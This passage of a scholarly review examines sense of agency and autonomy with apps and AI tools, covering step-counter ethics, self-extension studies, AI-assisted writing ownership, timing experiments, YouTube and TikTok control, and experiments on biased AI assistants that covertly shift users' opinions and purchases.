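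Serving its maker is also not enough to make an app illegitimate, because almost every product serves its maker. Legitimacy depends on whose interests prevail when the maker's and the user's conflict. A navigation app can take a driver home by the fastest route and show an advertisement at the end. But the driver would have a complaint if the company chose a slower route because a restaurant along it had paid for the traffic.

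Some users know how advertising works and accept it in exchange for a free app. Timms and Spurrett consider the same point about gamblers. Someone may go to a casino for fun, prepared to lose some money, but they still have to decide repeatedly whether they have had enough, and the machines interfere with that decision. Knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products and begins to have doubts, even though she knows exactly why she is seeing them.

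These examples don't show that such bargains are always worthless. A person who agrees to see advertisements has agreed to something fairly definite, which doesn't include every technique for making them stay longer. But if they know about those techniques and could leave without losing access to their bank, it would be patronising to say they haven't really accepted the deal. Timms and Spurrett could still call the app hostile, because hostility depends on people's interests, not their consent, but the user would have much less to complain about.

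### One step counter, three verdicts

A user installs a free step counter, funded by advertising, because they want to walk 8,000 steps a day. The app shows the day's total above an advertisement and reminds the user in the evening if they are short. It also sends alerts unrelated to walking, such as "See what's new". The company earns a little each time the user opens the app. Wagner, Madary, and Brown and Brooks don't discuss this example, but their arguments suggest the following verdicts.

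| | Wagner | Madary | Brown and Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening reminder | Part of the user's will, since it serves a goal they set | No illusion if the user reads it and decides to go for a walk | Mutualism |
| Advertisement under the total | Not part of the user's will, though they may have agreed to it | A possible hidden influence on what the user buys | The company's share of a fair exchange, if the cost is small |
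| "See what's new" alert | Not part of the user's will, since it serves the company's goal | Probably an illusion if the user taps out of habit but feels they chose to | Parasitic if it wastes the user's time for the company's benefit |

Under all three views, the reminder can be acceptable and the alert objectionable. Whether the user feels in control would not settle the matter under any of them, because someone could feel equally in control when tapping either one.

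They would disagree, however, about a user who pays for a version without advertisements or alerts but still opens the app thirty times a day without knowing why. Madary would be as worried as before. Brown and Brooks would have little to object to, since the company gains nothing from the extra visits, and Wagner could point out that the user still has the goal they chose the app for.

The alerts in the free version might get the user walking more, even though the company sends them only to sell advertising. For Brown and Brooks, this could be a mutualism, because biologists judge a relationship by how it helps or harms each party, and gut bacteria help their host without intending to. Wagner could welcome the extra steps but would have trouble calling the alerts part of the user's will, because the company would send them whatever the user's goal was. By Marin's criterion, the company's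 influence could be illegitimate even though it benefits the user, because the company is indifferent to the user's interests.

The three views also require different evidence. Wagner would need to know what goal the user set and whether they still endorse it, which the user can usually report. Researchers would have to test Madary's view while people were using the app. Brown and Brooks would need to know how the alerts harm users and what the company gains from them, and much of that information is in the company's records.

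## Whether people experience digital tools as part of their own agency

Company records can't show whether users experience an app as part of themselves, so researchers have asked people about their devices, looked at what they take credit for after using software, and measured how they perceive the timing of actions and effects. The results don't all agree, partly because of the methods and partly because dragging a cursor is very different from telling a program to carry out a task.

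### What people say about their devices

Harkin and Kuss held focus groups with 21 smartphone users, 11 of them women. They analysed the discussions using constructivist grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what participants say instead of testing an existing theory. Their main category was the phone as an extension of the self.

This is good evidence that some people find it natural to talk about their phones in this way, though a sample of 21 is too small to show how common it is. It is weaker evidence about control. Harkin and Kuss call participants' belief that users are in charge a "false perception of control", which could make compulsive use harder to treat. But a focus group can't show that this perception is false, because it records only what people say about their phone use, not what they do. They recommend comparing users' perceptions with real-time data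 from their phones. Heitmayer and Lahlou's camera study made a similar comparison and found that most participants were wrong about their phone use, but it didn't measure whether they felt that their phones were part of them.

People can also mean different things by "extension". Some may mean that the photos and messages on their phone reflect who they are, and others that they couldn't find their way home without it. In *Valuing digital possessions* (2022), Denegri-Knott, Jenkins and Lindley focus on what people can do with their devices. They interviewed 47 people in southern and central England, aged between 8 and 83, for up to four hours each. Participants listed all their digital possessions, including apps and accounts, and sorted them into those they valued and those they could happily discard. They then showed the interviewers how they used the ones they valued.

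Denegri-Knott and her colleagues found that their participants cared about what a digital possession let them do and didn't experience its lack of associated memories as a loss of value. Earlier researchers had concluded that people value digital possessions less than physical ones, partly because a file doesn't carry memories as a worn armchair does. Denegri-Knott's team describes what it calls "digital incorporation" in terms of goals at different levels. Someone who wants to be a caring friend may decide to respond to a friend's post, which requires certain taps. When the software suits all three, the person can use it much as they would use a limb, without noticing it.

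If an app is most fully part of someone when they don't notice it, this is hard to study through interviews. The interviewers partly addressed the problem by asking what would happen if a device broke or went missing. But the answers show dependence, and people can depend on something without experiencing it as part of who they are or what they can do. Most people depend on running water, for example, but few experience the pipes that way. The interviewers also concentrated on possessions that participants had already picked out as valuable, so the study provides little evidence about the dozens of other apps on a typical phone.

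Survey scales of smartphone self-extension can reach far more people, but they have the same ambiguity. If asked to rate the statement "My phone is part of me" from 1 to 7, a teenager who would be heartbroken to lose her photos and a courier who relies on its maps might both answer 6. Unless the scale has separate questions about identity and ability, these different experiences will get the same score. Even a well-designed scale collects considered opinions, and someone who has often heard phones described as extensions of the self may agree without ever having felt that way.

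### What people take credit for

People might treat a tool as part of themselves without saying so, for example by counting the information it provides as their own knowledge. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just searched the internet for explanations became more confident that they could answer unrelated questions without help, even compared with participants who had read the same explanations without searching for them. Emmaline Drew Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the basic effect in 2023. A better-known experiment, published in 2011, suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of computers, but a large replication project failed to reproduce that result in 2018.

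The search experiments suggest that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends. This could be because they experience the search engine as part of their minds, because finding answers easily makes them feel clever, or because they forget to account for the help they had.

Experiments on writing with AI give more detail, because researchers can record exactly who produced what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. For some problems, participants came up with the ideas alone, and for others they had to copy them from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, either alone or with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and its wording had come from.

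| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 79 |

When the chatbot supplied an idea and participants wrote it up, they correctly identified whose idea it was only 38% of the time, which is less accurate than a coin toss. They claimed most of these ideas as their own, and were about as confident in their answers as people who had let the chatbot do everything and were usually right.

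Participants also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with roughly a third of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. If the chatbot had become part of their thinking, the errors should mostly have gone one way. A simpler explanation is that in the second session they saw only the sentence and used it to work out who had thought of the idea. More than half said that features such as tone, grammar or length could help them tell whether AI had been involved. Similarly, people in the "I Spy" experiment who were unsure who had stopped the cursor relied on whatever clue they had.

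The memory test also took place a week later. To find out how people regard a text when they have just finished it, researchers measure psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had 31 people produce short stories of 150 to 200 words. Each participant wrote one story alone and got GPT-3.5 to write three others from prompts of different lengths. They then rated how far each story felt like theirs, how responsible they felt for it and how connected to it they felt. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

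- 1.8 with a prompt of at least three words
- 3.9 with a prompt of 50 to 100 words
- 4.6 with a prompt of 150 to 200 words
- 6.3 for the story they wrote alone

Longer prompts gave participants more influence over the story, and several said this made it feel more like theirs. But influence and effort don't fully explain ownership. The longest prompts were about as long as the stories themselves, and participants found writing them no less demanding than writing a story alone, yet they felt much less ownership than when they wrote alone. In a second experiment with even longer prompts, ownership levelled off. People seem to care about having chosen the actual words, which prompting doesn't let them do. Small differences in how words are added to a text may matter too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites a study in which people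 felt more ownership when they inserted AI suggestions themselves than when the software did it automatically.

People may put their names to a text that doesn't feel like theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards in four ways: writing the text themselves, editing a text from GPT-3, choosing one of its texts, or receiving one. Participants mostly felt that the three kinds of AI postcard belonged to the AI. But when they uploaded the cards to a website and filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI for each of these kinds.

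An author's name is therefore poor evidence that the author experiences the AI as part of the self. Some participants had practical reasons for not crediting the AI, and one thought people would be offended to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Others described the AI as "really just a tool", which is closer to self-extension, although their ownership ratings were generally low.

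Draxler and colleagues also tested whether people feel more ownership of a text that sounds like them. Half of the participants used a version of GPT-3 adapted to their own writing, while the other half used an ordinary version that they believed had been adapted. The adapted texts were measurably closer to participants' writing, but participants felt no more ownership of them. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a second study with 96 people, participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to its ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human, so they didn't treat the AI quite like another person either.

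### What the timing of actions suggests

Ratings and bylines both depend on what people think they ought to say. Researchers can avoid asking about control by measuring intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect, though its link to the feeling of agency is disputed. Bergström et al. (2022), who use this measure, say it is unclear whether objective and subjective measures relate to control "in the same sense".

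If extension begins with the body, input through the skin should produce a strong effect, and in Coyle's experiment it did. When participants pressed a key that triggered a beep, the gap between the two seemed 43 milliseconds shorter than it was. When they tapped their own arms and a sensor triggered the beep, the gap seemed 109 milliseconds shorter. Bergström and colleagues report that this advantage for skin has since appeared in a second study. However, people who tap their own arm feel the tap in both the hand and the arm, and the extra sensation could make the gap seem shorter without making them feel more in control.

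Coyle's second experiment is more relevant to everyday software. Participants used a mouse to hit one of two targets, and a beep followed. The computer could help by pulling the cursor towards the nearer target. There were four levels of help, from none to finishing the movement for them. With no help or mild help, the 24 participants underestimated the gap between the click and the beep by about 16 or 17 milliseconds. They overestimated it by 10 milliseconds with medium help and by 5 with high help.

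Coyle suggests that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without reducing their sense of agency, but that beyond it they lose some of that sense, even when the computer has guessed their intentions correctly. This would explain why people rarely object to the small corrections that touchscreens make to their taps. But the differences Coyle found were small compared with the variation between people, and the overall result only just reached statistical significance. Coyle also recognises that the location of any tipping point would depend on the task.

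In another assistance study, described in the review by Limerick and colleagues, participants aimed at targets with a joystick while the experimenters varied how much control it gave them. When participants missed, less control went with less binding, as in Coyle's experiment, but this pattern disappeared when they hit the target. People may care less about who steered the cursor if it ends up where they wanted. That would help explain how people can experience a tool as part of their own abilities even when it does much of the work.

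#### Speaking instead of pressing

Voice commands let users give direct instructions without touching anything. In *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces* (2015), Limerick, Moore and Coyle had participants either press a key or say "go", and then played a tone. They conclude that people's sense of agency is significantly lower for voice commands.

Their results don't support such a firm conclusion. In the first experiment, with 14 people, average binding was 46 milliseconds for both kinds of command, but it was statistically significant only for the key because the results for voice varied much more from person to person. The computer also counted the action from the end of the spoken word, while participants thought of it as happening at the start, so the gap they experienced was about 800 milliseconds instead of the intended 500.

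A second experiment corrected this, and the averages were further apart, at 94 milliseconds for the key and −10 for voice. But only 13 people's results counted, and this time binding was not significant even for the key. In both experiments, Limerick and colleagues tested each kind of command separately and reported no direct test of the difference between them. The experiments make it reasonable to guess that people feel less agency when they speak to a computer, perhaps because speaking uses mental resources that they also need for thinking, or because it provides fewer sensations than pressing a key.

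#### Sharing a task with a computer

The computer in the voice experiments only recognised a word and played a tone. Sukhvinder Obhi and P. Hall studied what happens when a computer seems to act as a partner. Participants pressed a key to produce a tone while a partner hidden behind a screen, either a person or a computer, did the same. After each tone, participants were told who had caused it. With a human partner, they showed binding whoever had caused the tone, as if they felt "we did that". With a computer partner, they showed no binding, even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves.

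If people experienced the computer as an extension of themselves, its presence should have made no difference to the effect, or even strengthened it. But this computer was of no use to them. It was less like a tool than something else that could be credited with the result. People might respond differently to a computer that was carrying out their instructions.

### Telling a computer what to do

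In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) based their first experiment on an earlier one with pairs of people, in which a leader pressed a button and a follower responded by pressing another. The leaders had shown binding for the follower's action but not for its effect. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer that spoke in a synthetic voice.

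The participants, 35 of whom they included in the analysis, took part online. On each trial, the following happened:

1. The participant pressed a key.
2. A beep sounded.
3. The computer said "up", "down", "left" or "right".
4. A square on the screen moved in that direction.

In the "specific" condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer named the same direction. In the "general" condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. Participants estimated one of the three gaps on each trial and knew beforehand which one it would be.

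Didion and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the experiment. The computer responded to the beep, not directly to the participant, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. The second experiment removed the beep and turned the task into a game. A small ghost moved left or right, and participants won or lost ten points depending on the direction. They could choose the direction with the arrow keys but not with the space bar. The analysis included data from 47 people.

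People's errors depended on how long the gap really was, so Didion and colleagues first removed this effect statistically. In the table, a negative score means a gap seemed relatively short.

| Gap | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Reliably below zero | (no beep) |
| Beep to computer's voice | Not reliably different from zero | (no beep) |
| Key press to computer's voice | (not measured) | −42 ms, reliably below zero |
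| Computer's voice to movement | Reliably above zero | +31 ms, not reliably different from zero |

Didion and colleagues conclude that participants felt agency over the computer's response but not over the movement that followed. Only the second experiment supports the claim about the computer's response. In the first, the gap before the computer spoke showed no reliable binding, perhaps because of the beep in between. Choosing the direction made no difference to participants' time estimates in either experiment.

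The second half depends on what a score of zero means. When researchers use an ordinary regression to remove the effect of a gap's length, the remaining errors average about zero across the whole experiment. A score of zero therefore means that the error was typical for this experiment, not that the estimate was accurate. If one gap scores well below zero, another has to score above it. The scores show that the movement seemed less closely tied to the event before it than the computer's voice did to the key press, but they can't show that participants felt no agency over the movement. Didion and colleagues say that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern, which supports the difference between the gaps but doesn't provide the missing baseline.

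The first gap also began when participants moved a finger and felt the key go down, whereas the last began with a voice. Since moving a hand seems to shorten the judged gap whether or not the person meant to move it, some of the difference in judged length may be unrelated to agency. A useful comparison would be a condition in which participants pressed nothing and only heard the computer speak and saw the ghost move.

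#### When people say "I caused that"

In the second experiment, participants also rated how far they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). This time their ratings depended heavily on the type of command. Participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they used an arrow key, and mostly denied it when they used the space bar.

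Although the ghost moved only after they pressed a key, participants seem to have taken the question to be about its direction, and on that reading their denials were correct. They could choose the direction with the arrow keys but not with the space bar. Their judgements of agency varied with their actual control, while their time estimates were the same in both conditions.

Participants who used the arrow keys may simply have been claiming credit for wins. They chose to collect points in 99% of trials, so success and choice nearly always went together. But participants who used the space bar gave low ratings whether they won or lost, which suggests that choice mattered more than winning. Trials in which someone deliberately steered the ghost towards a loss were too rare for Didion and colleagues to analyse. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people would be equally ready to say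 "I caused that" when a specific instruction turned out badly, which is the case that matters most for blame.

The ratings are consistent with Joshi and Vogel's findings about prompts. In both studies, people identified more closely with a result when they had specified it in more detail. Pressing the space bar is rather like giving a chatbot a three-word prompt, because the person starts the process but the computer determines nearly everything important about the result.

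### Using a tool and sending an agent

"Extension" describes direct manipulation fairly well if it means extending what people can do. When someone drags a file or steers a cursor, their movements continuously guide what happens, and a little help from the computer does not seem to reduce their agency much. The interviews suggest that people can stop noticing apps that serve their goals well. The timing experiments do not measure whether a phone also feels like part of who someone is, as it did for Harkin and Kuss's participants.

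The word "extension" fits less well when people give an instruction and the software works out the rest. In *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues (2022) tie the sense of agency so closely to voluntary movement that they leave passive help, such as music recommendations, out of their review. They also think talk of "shared agency" between people and machines can be deceptive. They argue that users have a strong sense of agency only when events follow from their own intentions, so the system would have to understand those intentions and help carry them out.

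That requirement is easy to meet when the instruction is complete. A short script that renames files exactly as its user specified leaves the computer nothing to decide, so using it is more like pressing an arrow key than hiring an assistant. A request such as "Plan my trip to Lisbon" leaves almost everything open. The important difference is how much the software has to decide, and the same chatbot could be given either kind of instruction.

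Users appear to think about AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, in terms of permission. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent for five different tasks, and asked separately about the quality of the agent's work and whether it had done more than they meant it to. The students often tolerated imperfect work, but not unauthorised action on tasks that couldn't be undone or that other people would see. A person's own hand can be clumsy but can't exceed its authority, so a student who complains that an agent has done so is treating it as a separate party.

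A defender of extension could say that these users hadn't had time to get used to the software. The experiments on AI writing and computer commands lasted a few hours at most, while the people who talked about their phones and apps had often used them for years. With long practice, people who work with the same assistant every day might come to notice it less, as experienced drivers mostly think about the road rather than the car, particularly if they learn to predict what it will do. But an assistant that makes its own decisions and is regularly updated is much harder to get used to than a car, which responds the same way every time the driver turns the wheel.

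## Whether feeling in control is a sign of being in control

Madary argues that when people lose control while using an app, their sense of agency often doesn't drop, because the app can feel smooth and predictable even while they merely react to it. A drop would be useful to them, as it is to experienced drivers, who may stop noticing the car but find out at once if the brakes fail. One way to check whether the feeling matches actual control is to ask people when they feel out of control and see whether anything in the app explains it.

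### What YouTube users complain about

Lukoff and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 US users of YouTube's mobile app who had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week. Each person named three things that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time in the app, and three that made them feel least in control. Of the 720 answers, 467 named a specific feature.

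| Feature | Mentions | Share saying it lowered control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Playlists, viewing history and statistics | 67 | 3% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Play controls, such as pause | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

Users often felt less in control where they really did have less say. Autoplay starts a video the user didn't ask for, whereas a playlist contains videos the user picked earlier and then ends. One participant found it "weird for the app to start acting before I've told it to".

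Irrelevant recommendations always lowered users' sense of control, but answers about relevant ones split almost evenly. Some people liked getting recommendations that matched their tastes. Others watched one good documentary after another and later wondered how they had ended up doing so. They had enjoyed themselves and nothing in the app had surprised them, but they still recognised that they had lost control.

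The survey can't show when participants recognised that they had lost control. Lukoff and colleagues asked for judgements of agency, so a participant who complained of going down a "rabbit hole" may have felt in control at the time. The survey also can't show how often people feel out of control, because everyone had to give three reasons for feeling in control and three for feeling out of control. People may also judge themselves kindly. Twenty-eight answers credited the participant's own willpower for being in control, but only one mentioned willpower as a reason for being out of control, so some of the complaints about autoplay may be excuses.

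In the second part of the study, 13 YouTube users in Seattle drew changes on paper versions of the app's screens, first to make themselves feel more in control and then less. They also ranked mock-ups, such as home pages with unlimited, three or no recommendations. Participants wanted more control when they had a specific aim, such as cooking a recipe, but preferred YouTube to choose for them when they only wanted to relax. Some of the drawings meant to reduce control filled the home screen with endless videos, so participants didn't equate control with having more options. One participant said of a version without recommendations, "I'm in control, but the problem is I'm spending more time."

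*Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces* (Lukoff, 2022) describes an app for watching YouTube videos that let people switch between a search screen and a recommendations screen. In a trial with 46 people, the search screen gave them a greater sense of agency but didn't reduce the time they spent in the app. This feeling was accurate if they had wanted to watch for that long and were now choosing better videos, but if they had wanted to stop sooner, the search screen made them feel better without solving the problem. We can't tell which was true from viewing time without a record of what people intended.

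### Changing the TikTok feed

Monge Roffarello and De Luca changed the features themselves. Their 20 participants were aged 21 to 28, and five had recently given up TikTok. The participants logged into their own accounts on a tablet, where a browser extension could stop each video from playing until the user tapped it and could interrupt the endless scroll after a fixed number of videos until the user asked for more. Everyone tried all four combinations of these two changes. After 4 to 12 minutes, the researcher interrupted them, and they estimated how long they had been watching and filled in the Sense of Agency Scale.

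| Version of the feed | Agency score | Overestimate of time | Time between scrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Pages instead of endless scroll | 4.75 | 277 seconds | 17.1 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds | 17.9 seconds |

Agency scores were reliably higher than for ordinary TikTok only when participants had to tap to play. The logs showed slightly slower scrolling in all three altered versions, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

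The time estimates are harder to interpret and are weaker evidence than the questionnaire. Monge Roffarello and De Luca wanted to measure the immediate feeling of agency, but intentional binding needs a single action with a single effect, which a continuous feed doesn't provide. They instead used errors in judging time, which other researchers have linked to reduced awareness. But people who are deeply absorbed usually underestimate how much time has passed, and these participants overestimated it. The errors also varied greatly from person to person, and the paper reports no significance test for them.

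Having to tap gives users real control over whether each video starts, so the higher scores were at least partly accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether tapping also helps users stop when they mean to, because the researcher ended every session. Someone could tap "play" sixty times, feel in control of each tap, and still stay up too late. Participants also liked tapping less than they liked the pages, although the pages had little effect on their scores. One participant said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along".

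### When feeling in control makes persuasion easier

People tend to resist advertisements that seem to threaten their freedom to choose. Hu and Wise found in 2021 that the interactive parts of "playable" advertisements, which are short phone games, reduced this sense of threat and, with it, the resistance. Kang and Sundar had earlier found that people with a strong sense of agency took messages more seriously and were easier to persuade. Customisation may have a similar effect. Sundar argued in 2008 that people who can adjust what they see feel like participants in the communication and so think better of the content.

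Someone playing one of these games does control it, just as a customer on a test drive controls the car. The dealer offers that control in the hope that it will sell the car. Both the player and the customer are right to feel in control of the activity, but they can't tell from that feeling how much the seller is influencing what they buy. The feeling may even make that influence harder to resist.

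People who know what they have made themselves can still be wrong about what the software is doing. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with companion chatbots, participants who generated a picture of their chatbot felt more like the author of its appearance than those who got a ready-made one. Some of the chatbots also adapted their writing style to the user's, but participants rated the ones that didn't as more adaptive.

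*Losing Control!* (Finze, Trapp and Haug, 2024) reports a pilot study in which people read scenarios intended to make them more aware of how AI can nudge them. This awareness lowered their sense of agency, which in turn made them less keen to use AI. Reading a scenario changes people's beliefs about how much control they have without changing the control itself. If the new belief is true, their lower sense of agency is more accurate, but a false rumour about an app would presumably lower it too. The finding also suggests that a company could lose users by being open about its nudges.

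### Influence that people miss

Researchers have tested unnoticed influence most thoroughly with writing assistants. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

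Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two further experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some saw suggestions in favour of it as they typed, and others read a list of the same arguments before starting. The suggestions moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Views shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and used four other topics, including the death penalty, with similar results.

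Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This may slightly exaggerate how unaware they were of its influence at first, because people who have just adopted a view are likely to find arguments for it reasonable.

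*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how people can miss how much an assistant influences their writing. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked them what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a second or two of silence, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of asking themselves what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because "they weren't wrong".

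These writers felt in full control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment and found that the topics of the suggestions carried over into the essays, and not only because people accepted the suggested text. One of the 19 writers noticed that the assistant seemed "skewed in its agenda" and argued against it, but in doing so still wrote about the points in its suggestions.

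Shoppers can also be influenced without noticing it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep. A random fifth of the catalogue counted as "sponsored". When a chatbot listed sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one. When it also tried to persuade them, 61% did, but only 22% reported noticing any bias.

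So persuasion changed the choices of at least 34% of the people who met it. Even if everyone who noticed the bias was among them, about 12% changed their choice without noticing. A chatbot told to hide its intentions was less effective, with 41% choosing a sponsored book and 15% noticing any bias. (Here the increase is about the same size as the share who noticed, so this arithmetic can't show that anyone was moved unawares, though it seems very likely.)

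Some reports of unnoticed influence have weaker evidence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. The judgements shifted, and the change was still present two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt because they found this chatbot no more or less likeable and convincing than a neutral one. But people can like someone and find them convincing while knowing that person is trying to persuade them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that AI summaries in mock search results shifted readers' views, and did so more when placed at the top of the page than in the middle. This shows that the summaries influenced readers, but not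 whether readers noticed.

### Noticing influence and resisting it

The most realistic experiment found much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations.

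One reason is that the quiet chatbot seldom got the chance, and four in ten of its users never saw it mention basic income. Yet its users still rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. These averages don't show how many people noticed, but they do show that hiding an influence for weeks is harder than hiding it during one essay. However, these participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion.

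The open conversation was far easier to recognise as an attempt to persuade. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chat about autumn, but it still changed their minds. In the book experiment, 55% of people chose a sponsored book even with a warning and clear labels, not reliably fewer than without the warning and labels. In the second writing experiment, telling people about the assistant's bias beforehand did not reduce its effect.

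*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with flattery. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but had no reliable effect on how sure they were of being in the right. The estimates don't rule out a small benefit.

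These results mean that people's awareness of an influence is a poor guide to how strongly it affects them. But someone who hears an argument, knows it is meant to persuade them and finds it good has changed their mind in the ordinary way, without losing control.

### What people notice and what they miss

People are fairly good at noticing when software acts without them, such as when a video starts by itself or a suggestion interrupts their thinking, but much worse at noticing how it has selected what they see. The comparator model would predict this. Autoplay starts a video the user didn't ask for, whereas an accepted suggestion appears in the text exactly as the user expected, so no mismatch weakens the feeling of agency.

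A single writer also can't tell whether an assistant has changed their essay, because they don't have the version they would have written without it. Williams-Ceci's team could detect the change by comparing hundreds of people who had the suggestions with hundreds who didn't. Someone who stays on YouTube until two in the morning, by contrast, can compare the time with when they meant to go to bed.

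The evidence counts against a general illusion of control. People complain about losing control of their time, they mostly blame features that do take decisions away from them, and they felt more in control when one of those features was changed. There is better support for the narrower claim that people can feel in control of what they write or buy while a system selects the ideas and products they consider. But that support comes mainly from studies of systems that researchers had deliberately biased, so it is stronger evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

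Most of these experiments also measured whether people noticed a bias, not whether they felt in control. These are different, since a shopper may know that a salesperson is biased and still feel in control of the purchase. Bhat and colleagues did ask participants about control, but only after they had finished writing.

### A direct test of the illusion

To test Madary's claim directly, researchers would have to measure felt control and actual control in the same session. They could ask people about felt control, and measure actual control by varying what people intend and seeing whether the outcome changes. An experiment on a video app might go like this:

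1. Before opening the app, participants confirm that either 5 or 20 minutes of watching would suit them that day. A random draw decides which they will aim for.
2. The app randomly shows one of two feeds that look and respond alike. The plain feed contains new videos from channels the person follows, and the "holding" feed contains whatever is most likely to keep them watching.
3. At a random moment, a message asks what they are trying to do and how much in control they feel, from 0 to 100.
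4. Participants stop when they like. The next day, they say whether they are glad they stopped when they did.

If $T_5$ and $T_{20}$ are the average lengths of sessions with each aim, then a simple measure of actual control is

$C = \dfrac{T_{20} - T_5}{20 - 5}$.

When sessions follow people's aims exactly, $C$ is 1. When the aim makes no difference, it is 0. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

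| | Plain feed | Holding feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average session when aiming for 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average session when aiming for 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Actual control, $C$ | 12/15 = 0.8 | 3/15 = 0.2 |

If felt control averaged 75 with both feeds, Madary would be right about this app, because people would have lost most of their control without feeling any difference. If it fell from 75 to 30, their feeling of control would have reflected the loss. The researchers should also report the average overrun, because $C$ would still be 1 if everyone stayed exactly ten minutes longer than they meant to.

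Participants might also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who plans to spend 5 minutes and finds an excellent lecture hasn't lost control by watching to the end. The answers in steps 3 and 4 would help identify such cases, and if most people who overran were glad they did, a low $C$ would be weak evidence of lost control. Asking people what they are doing may also remind them to stop, so the researchers could leave out the message in half of the sessions and check whether those sessions lasted longer.

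The experiment could test Madary's explanation as well as the illusion itself if the app responded to each swipe with a slight delay in a random half of sessions. If the delay lowered felt control but did not change $C$ or the average overrun, then a smooth interface would be sustaining a feeling of control that had little to do with whether people could stop.

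## What health apps do to their users' autonomy

People who install a health app usually want it to change what they do, whereas few people install a video app to change how long they watch. If an evening reminder prompts someone to take a walk they don't feel like taking, they are acting against what they want at that moment, but that may be why they installed the app.

The app may also have better information than the user. Nobody can count their own steps all day or take their own pulse while asleep. Some people also want expert direction. *Engagement Features in Physical Activity Smartphone Apps* describes two focus groups with 13 adults who did less than two hours of physical activity a week. They wanted an exercise app to include medical guidance, and saw exercise more as a matter of health or duty than of pleasure. If someone like this follows every prompt without question, an observer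 would find it hard to tell whether they are letting a program control their life or sensibly taking advice about something they know little about.

A health app can affect how much control its users feel they have, their reasons for acting, and what they actually do. An app that changes one of these may not change the others, and few researchers have measured all three together.

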